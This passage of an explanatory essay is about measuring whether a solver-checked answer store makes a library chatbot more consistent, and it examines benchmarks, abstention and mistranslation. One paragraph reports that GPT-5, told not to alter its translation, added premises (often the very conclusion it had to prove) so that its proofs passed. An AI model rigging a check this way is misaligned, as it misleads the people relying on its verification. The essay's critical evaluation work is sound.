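An audit finds individual faults in a store, but to decide whether the store and its solver are worth keeping, the library has to compare the chatbot's answers with and without them. The result depends heavily on what the library counts.

### What to count

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | of the rules whose condition the answers accept, the share whose conclusion they reject | errors that no rule covers |
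| Satisfiable sets | the share of sets of related questions whose answers can all be true together | how many answers in a set are wrong |
| Revision cost | the smallest number of commitments to change before the rest fit together | which commitments are wrong |
| Accuracy | the share of answers that are right | whether the wrong answers clash |
| Abstention | the share of questions that get no definite answer | whether the question had one |

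In the earlier case, the chatbot correctly reports Ana's overdue book but wrongly lets her borrow and reserve. Its answers break both applicable rules, so the violation rate is 100% and the set is unsatisfiable. The revision cost is only one, because the smallest repair is to withdraw the true statement about the book.

Scores that count satisfiable sets also depend on the number of answers in each set. If each answer has a 5% chance of contradicting the earlier ones, 77% of five-answer sets stay satisfiable, but only 36% of twenty-answer sets do. A model can therefore look much worse on one benchmark than on another just because the first asks more questions about each case.

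### The case-file benchmark

Salla and colleagues built a benchmark of 390 case files, each with its own facts and rules about something like a schedule, an access policy or a diagnosis. Of these, 120 cover logical relations, 100 cover times and capacities, 80 cover policy rules, and 90 deliberately leave some questions open. The files come with 2,450 sets of about five related questions each. For each question, the model labels a statement as entailed by the file, contradicted by it or unknown.

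After each answer, the same model translates the answer into a commitment, which is the statement's atom if the label was "entailed", its negation if the label was "contradicted", and nothing if the label was "unknown". A solver tests the commitment together with the formal case file and the earlier commitments. If these are inconsistent, the system gives the model the unsatisfiable core and two attempts at a repair. The system first tries to change the current label or weaken the current commitment, and withdraws earlier commitments only if that fails. Among the repairs that pass, it chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments, and breaks ties by keeping the current label. If both attempts fail, the current answer becomes "unknown".

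The results for DeepSeek-R1 are typical of the five models that took the full set of tests. Times are relative to the plain model's.

| Method | Accuracy | Satisfiable sets | Revision cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| majority vote over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| solver check | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
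| solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

Contradictory sets fell from 44% to 6%, but wrong answers fell only from 20% to 15%. Majority voting was one percentage point more accurate than the solver with repair, for this model and for each of the other four, but it took much longer and left 37% of DeepSeek-R1's sets contradictory.

Salla and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributes. These are averages over the five models.

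| Version | Accuracy | Satisfiable sets | Revision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| no solver | 0.77 | 0.52 | 2.2 |
| check, with "unknown" after a clash | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| repair without showing the core | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| repair with the core | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.4 |
| repair that may change only the current answer | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| repair with one attempt instead of two | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

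The check alone, which replaces a clashing answer with "unknown", accounts for 32 of the 39 points gained in satisfiable sets. Showing the model the core adds three points over having it try again, and the freedom to withdraw earlier answers adds two.

### Testing the result

The solver and the benchmark use the same translations. If the model mistranslates "Ana may borrow" into a formula that conflicts with nothing, the solver passes the answer and the benchmark counts the set as consistent. The same translator handles the plain model's answers, but only the system with the solver revises its answers until their translations pass, so the score favors that system.

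Annotators found 92.75% of the translated commitments correct. If errors are independent, all five commitments in a set are right with probability

0.9275⁵ ≈ 0.69

About 31% of sets would then contain a mistranslated commitment. Many of these mistakes won't change whether the set is satisfiable, but 31% is large compared with the 6% of sets that the benchmark counts as contradictory. The 92.75% figure is also a little uncertain, because the text describes a sample of 25 cases per subject area while the table gives results out of 40.

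Salla and colleagues answer that every failed translation led to the label "unknown", which prevented false verdicts of consistency. This seems to conflict with their own list of eight failures, three of which were missing atoms. A formula with a missing atom is still valid input, so the solver reports no error. An answer labeled "unknown" also commits the model to nothing, which makes the set easier to satisfy.

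They also write that the gain doesn't come from abstention, because the share of "unknown" answers barely changed. For DeepSeek-R1, adding the check raised that share from 18% to 19% and the share of satisfiable sets from 62% to 92%. But this version of the system removes a contradiction by changing an answer to "unknown". Making 30 more sets in every hundred satisfiable takes at least 30 such changes among about 510 answers, which alone would raise the share of "unknown" answers by nearly 6 percentage points. It could have risen by only one point if many other answers stopped being "unknown" at the same time, but the check gives no reason to expect that.

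These figures for DeepSeek-R1 come from a second table, in which the plain model has an accuracy of 0.68 and 62% satisfiable sets, compared with 0.80 and 56% in the first. The figures for Qwen2.5-72B also differ (0.65 and 58% in the second table, 0.79 and 55% in the first), and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper also claims that solvers verified all the labels, but in the procedure it describes, three annotators labeled all 390 files and a solver then checked a sample of 50. The solver agreed with the annotators on all 50, so the labels are probably good.

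I still expect a better measurement to show at least part of the large rise in satisfiable sets, because the rise appears in both tables and in all the models. What it means for the user is less clear. The solver tests each answer against the case file as well as against earlier answers. If the file entails that Ana may not borrow, answering "entailed" to "Ana may borrow" makes the set unsatisfiable, even if it is the first answer. So if the translations are correct, a wrong answer in a satisfiable set must be either "unknown" to a question that the file settles or a definite answer to one that it leaves open. After repair, 15% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were wrong and only 6% of its sets were contradictory, so most of the remaining errors must be of these two kinds or come from mistranslation.

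The same reasoning suggests a comparison with a solver working alone, which is missing from the paper. Given a correct formal case file, a solver can work out all three labels without an answer from the model to check.

### Where a contradiction can go

A contradiction that disappears from the record may have turned into another kind of failure. Each kind needs its own measurement.

| Destination | Example in the library | Measurement that exposes it |
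|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "Ana may borrow" enters the record as "Ana may borrow once she returns the atlas" | a second translator who hasn't seen the first formula, and people who read a sample |
| Abstention | "Please ask at the desk" | the share of settled questions that get a definite answer |
| Text never recorded | the chat refuses the loan, but a follow-up email grants it | people compare the claims in complete transcripts |
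| Consistent falsehood | every reply repeats the same wrong due date | a comparison with the shelf, the register or another outside source |
| Conflict among the rules | one rule lets staff borrow and another refuses them | a solver run on the rules with invented members |
| Stale entries | the chatbot refuses Ana after she returns the atlas | questions with known answers after every change |

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested for mistranslation without using reference translations. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate logic problems into Lean and prove each problem's conclusion true in one run and false in another. If both proofs succeed, the two translations must differ or the premises must contradict each other. Both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of 203 problems from the FOLIO benchmark, depending on the model and the prompt. Seven problems had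 contradictory premises, so the test can also expose conflicts among rules.

The test misses an error that both runs share. Kim and colleagues also separated translation from proof and told the models not to change the translation in the second step. GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs, most often the conclusion it had to prove, and comparing the two files revealed this. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises. Its mistakes were already in the translation, so they appeared in both files and the comparison could not reveal them. In a separate run, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the model that judged the translations missed the error.

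A second translation by the answering model is also weak evidence because the model may misread the problem the same way again. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, found that reasoning models often solve a problem in their notes before they write a program to solve it. They examined 84 programs written after the notes had reached a wrong answer, all of which searched for the answer independently. Thirty-seven printed the same wrong answer. These programs hadn't copied it from the notes, so the model had probably misread the problem the same way both times.

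Abstention is easier to measure. Mohammad and Hasan gave four small models 204 problems and asked about each claim and its negation. Qwen2.5-3B had by far the fewest contradictions, but it gave a definite answer to only 7.4% of the problems, or about 15. TinyLlama gave a definite answer to 79.4% but overcommitted on every problem, meaning that its probabilities for the claim and the negation added up to more than one. Ranking the models by consistency alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first, even though it hardly ever answers. In tests by Kim and colleagues, two larger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, also reported "uncertain" for about 27% of the problems in a set where every problem has a yes-or-no label, although some of the wording is ambiguous. Amazon's checker, with its recall of about 15%, and the Cedar rules that blocked nearly every write have the same weakness.

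Some abstentions are correct. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes an "unknown" that follows from the premises from one that only reflects the model's uncertainty. A solver can tell them apart if the premises are formalized correctly. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) offers a test that needs no solver. The test presents each multiple-choice question once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Abstaining on the first version is an error, and so is choosing an option on the second.

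Whether a model abstains can also depend on the wording of the question. In an example from *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), GPT-5.4 nano completed a five-step proof when it had to choose between true and false, but abstained on the same problem when the prompt offered "unknown". Rerunning the problems a model abstained on without that option shows how many it could have answered.

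For now, human readers need to check text that isn't recorded in the store. *VISTA* (2025) describes a system that checks conversations turn by turn. It was tested on dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier remark. Among the versions using DeepSeek, the best at finding contradictions caught only 61.2% of them, and about 89.5% of those it flagged were real. At those rates, dialogues with 100 flagged contradictions would contain about 146 real ones.

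No consistency measure can detect a false answer that a model gives consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its standard reply and in 15 further samples. Finding such errors requires a source outside the model. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that gave more consistent answers were also more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after adjustment for medical knowledge. Within a single model, consistency didn't predict which topics the model got wrong, so the link across models may reflect some other difference between them.

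A store can make such errors worse by discarding uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several possible conclusions with their probabilities. When the researchers kept only the most likely conclusion, the agent's success rate on simulated household tasks fell from 59.9% to 28.7%.

An abstention can conceal conflicting rules. The benchmark in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) counts "indeterminate" as the right response to contradictory premises, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to use the label that way. The paper acknowledges that a model may choose it without detecting the contradiction. Asking the model which premises conflict would show whether it had detected one.

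### A tally of 1,000 answers

A reduction like the 78% reported for *LogicVault* counts only contradictions. The invented tally below shows how different the result can look when all failures are counted. It covers 1,000 questions, all with definite answers, and counts each failure once.

| Outcome | Store without solver | Store with solver |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded contradiction | 100 | 20 |
| Error hidden by mistranslation | 10 | 18 |
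| Contradiction in unrecorded text | 20 | 26 |
| Consistent falsehood | 50 | 56 |
| Error from conflicting rules | 4 | 5 |
| Error from a stale entry | 6 | 9 |
| All wrong answers | 190 | 134 |
| Needless abstention | 20 | 44 |
| All failures | 210 | 178 |

Recorded contradictions fall by 80%, wrong answers by 29% and all failures by 15%. Of the 80 contradictions that disappeared, 32 became right answers, 24 became abstentions and 24 became other kinds of error. The system with the solver is still better, and it should suit a library that considers a wrong answer far worse than a referral to the desk. But members would notice a much smaller improvement than the 80% fall in contradictions suggests.

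Part of the gain also comes from answering fewer questions. Suppose the system without a solver withheld its 24 least certain answers, and 16 of those were wrong. It would then abstain as often as the system with the solver and give 174 wrong answers, so the solver itself would account for 40 fewer wrong answers instead of 56.

### How models keep track without a store

The size of any gain depends on how badly the model does by itself. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. After every turn, the model must list the hypotheses that still fit the evidence. A program computes the correct list, so scoring needs no human or model judge.

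In one task, the hypotheses are rules about three numbers. Suppose the candidates are "ascending", "sum above 10" and "range of at most 5". The model learns that 1, 2, 9 breaks the hidden rule. Those numbers are ascending and add up to 12, so only the third candidate survives. If a later turn corrects the label and 1, 2, 9 obeys the rule, the model has to drop the third candidate and restore the other two.

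Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure: changing the list when the evidence hasn't changed, failing to revise it after a correction, and changing it because of an irrelevant remark. In a pilot with irrelevant remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 46.7% of 135 examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9% and GPT-5.2 in 20.0%. Newer models probably do better. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B failed to revise its list in 60% of the number tasks that included a correction, though a task counts as failed if any of three attempts failed. Failures became more common as more turns separated the mistaken evidence from its correction.

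Instructions to track the evidence carefully didn't help this model, whose failure rate after corrections rose to 69%. Training with rewards for correct lists reduced the rate to 8%. The same training also reduced failures after corrections in a different task, diagnosing circuit faults, from 62.7% to 21.4%. Training is therefore a serious alternative to an external store for tracking evidence as it is corrected.

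BeliefTrack is close to an ideal case for a solver because its evidence needs almost no translation. It also clearly separates evidence from noise. Among the noise, remarks that appealed to authority misled the models most, but in a library, a remark from the head librarian may be the best evidence available.

Other failures are harder to list. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) uses more than 1.4 million chains of questions to test whether a model keeps to the period under discussion. Models often drifted from it even when they knew the facts. For example, a member who asks about last year's fines and then adds "and for students?" might get this year's rate. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, 2026) studied 2,400 series of conversations in which people's opinions could change. Models that adapted strongly to the user were poor at resisting drift, while those that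 stuck to facts missed real changes of mind. The seven models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

### A fair trial

The library could isolate the solver's contribution by running four versions of the chatbot on the same questions, all with the same current reasoning model.

| Version | Stored entries in the prompt | Extra computation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
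| B | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | the model rechecks its own answer | no |
| D | yes | translation, checks and repair | yes |

The difference between A and B is the effect of giving the model the record, and the difference between B and C is the effect of more thinking. If C and D use the same amount of computation, the difference between them is the effect of the solver. Most published comparisons include only something like A and something like D.

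People who don't know which version wrote a reply should read all of it, including emails, and compare it with the library's actual records. For a larger sample, a translator from a different model family can help if it never sees the system's own formulas. Amonkar and colleagues set a reasonable example by having Gemma 4 label the notes of three other models. A person who hadn't seen Gemma 4's labels gave the same ones on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

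The library should let all four versions abstain under the same rules and compare them at equal abstention rates. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues that a system that always answers, and answers equivalent questions consistently, must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem. The theorem concerns an idealized system, so it gives no error rate for a chatbot, but it is a reason to allow some abstention. At the other extreme, Ramírez and Alvarez tried a filter that rejected every translation it couldn't trace completely to the text. About 97% of the answers that passed were right, but the filter withheld 74% of all answers.

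It is hard to give both methods equal computation. Ramírez and Alvarez counted calls, tokens and time, and included a form of voting that stops early when the samples agree. On 120 ordering puzzles, Qwen3 4B scored 93.3% with the solver and 28.3% with either form of voting. However, the limit for each sampled answer was 128 tokens, while the limit for the solver's translation was at least 1,024. A model can hardly reason through an order of seven objects in 128 tokens, and voting solved none of the seven-object puzzles. The solver version also used more tokens per puzzle, 703 against 619 for ordinary voting.

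*Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) comes closer, but on a different task, finding a logical rule that fits a set of examples. With the same model, tasks and limit on rounds of model calls, a symbolic search guided by the model beat repeated generation in all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25 percentage points. The search also used fewer calls, although the limit doesn't cover its computing time.

*CPUNeSy* meets several of the conditions. For the legal and mathematical tests described earlier, the paper gave the model working in prose the complete chain of rules, reran the comparison with 2.2 to 3.1 times the budget, and counted every abstention as an error. But those tests cover one derivation at a time and don't measure whether a chatbot contradicts itself over a conversation.

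*LatticeMind* (2026), which describes a shared memory for several AI agents, comes closest to testing the same store with and without a checker. Removing either the contradiction checker or the component that reconciles conflicts lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points. With only 50 samples, the result for the checker narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.07). The library's trial would need far more samples. In the tally, with 1,000 answers per version, the difference between 174 and 134 wrong answers is about 2.5 standard errors if the answers are independent. But answers in one conversation tend to share mistakes, so the trial should treat each conversation as one unit.

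The choice of model alone can determine whether adding a symbolic component improves results. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), adding symbolic candidates let Llama 3.1 8B solve 36 more problems, Qwen2.5 7B 22 more and GPT-OSS-20B 15 more. GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing, because it found the same solutions without them.

Baselines also go out of date quickly. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports 30.8% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with at most 18.3% for language models from before September 2025 under a matched token budget. Those models are more than a year old, so the result doesn't show that the method would beat a current model.
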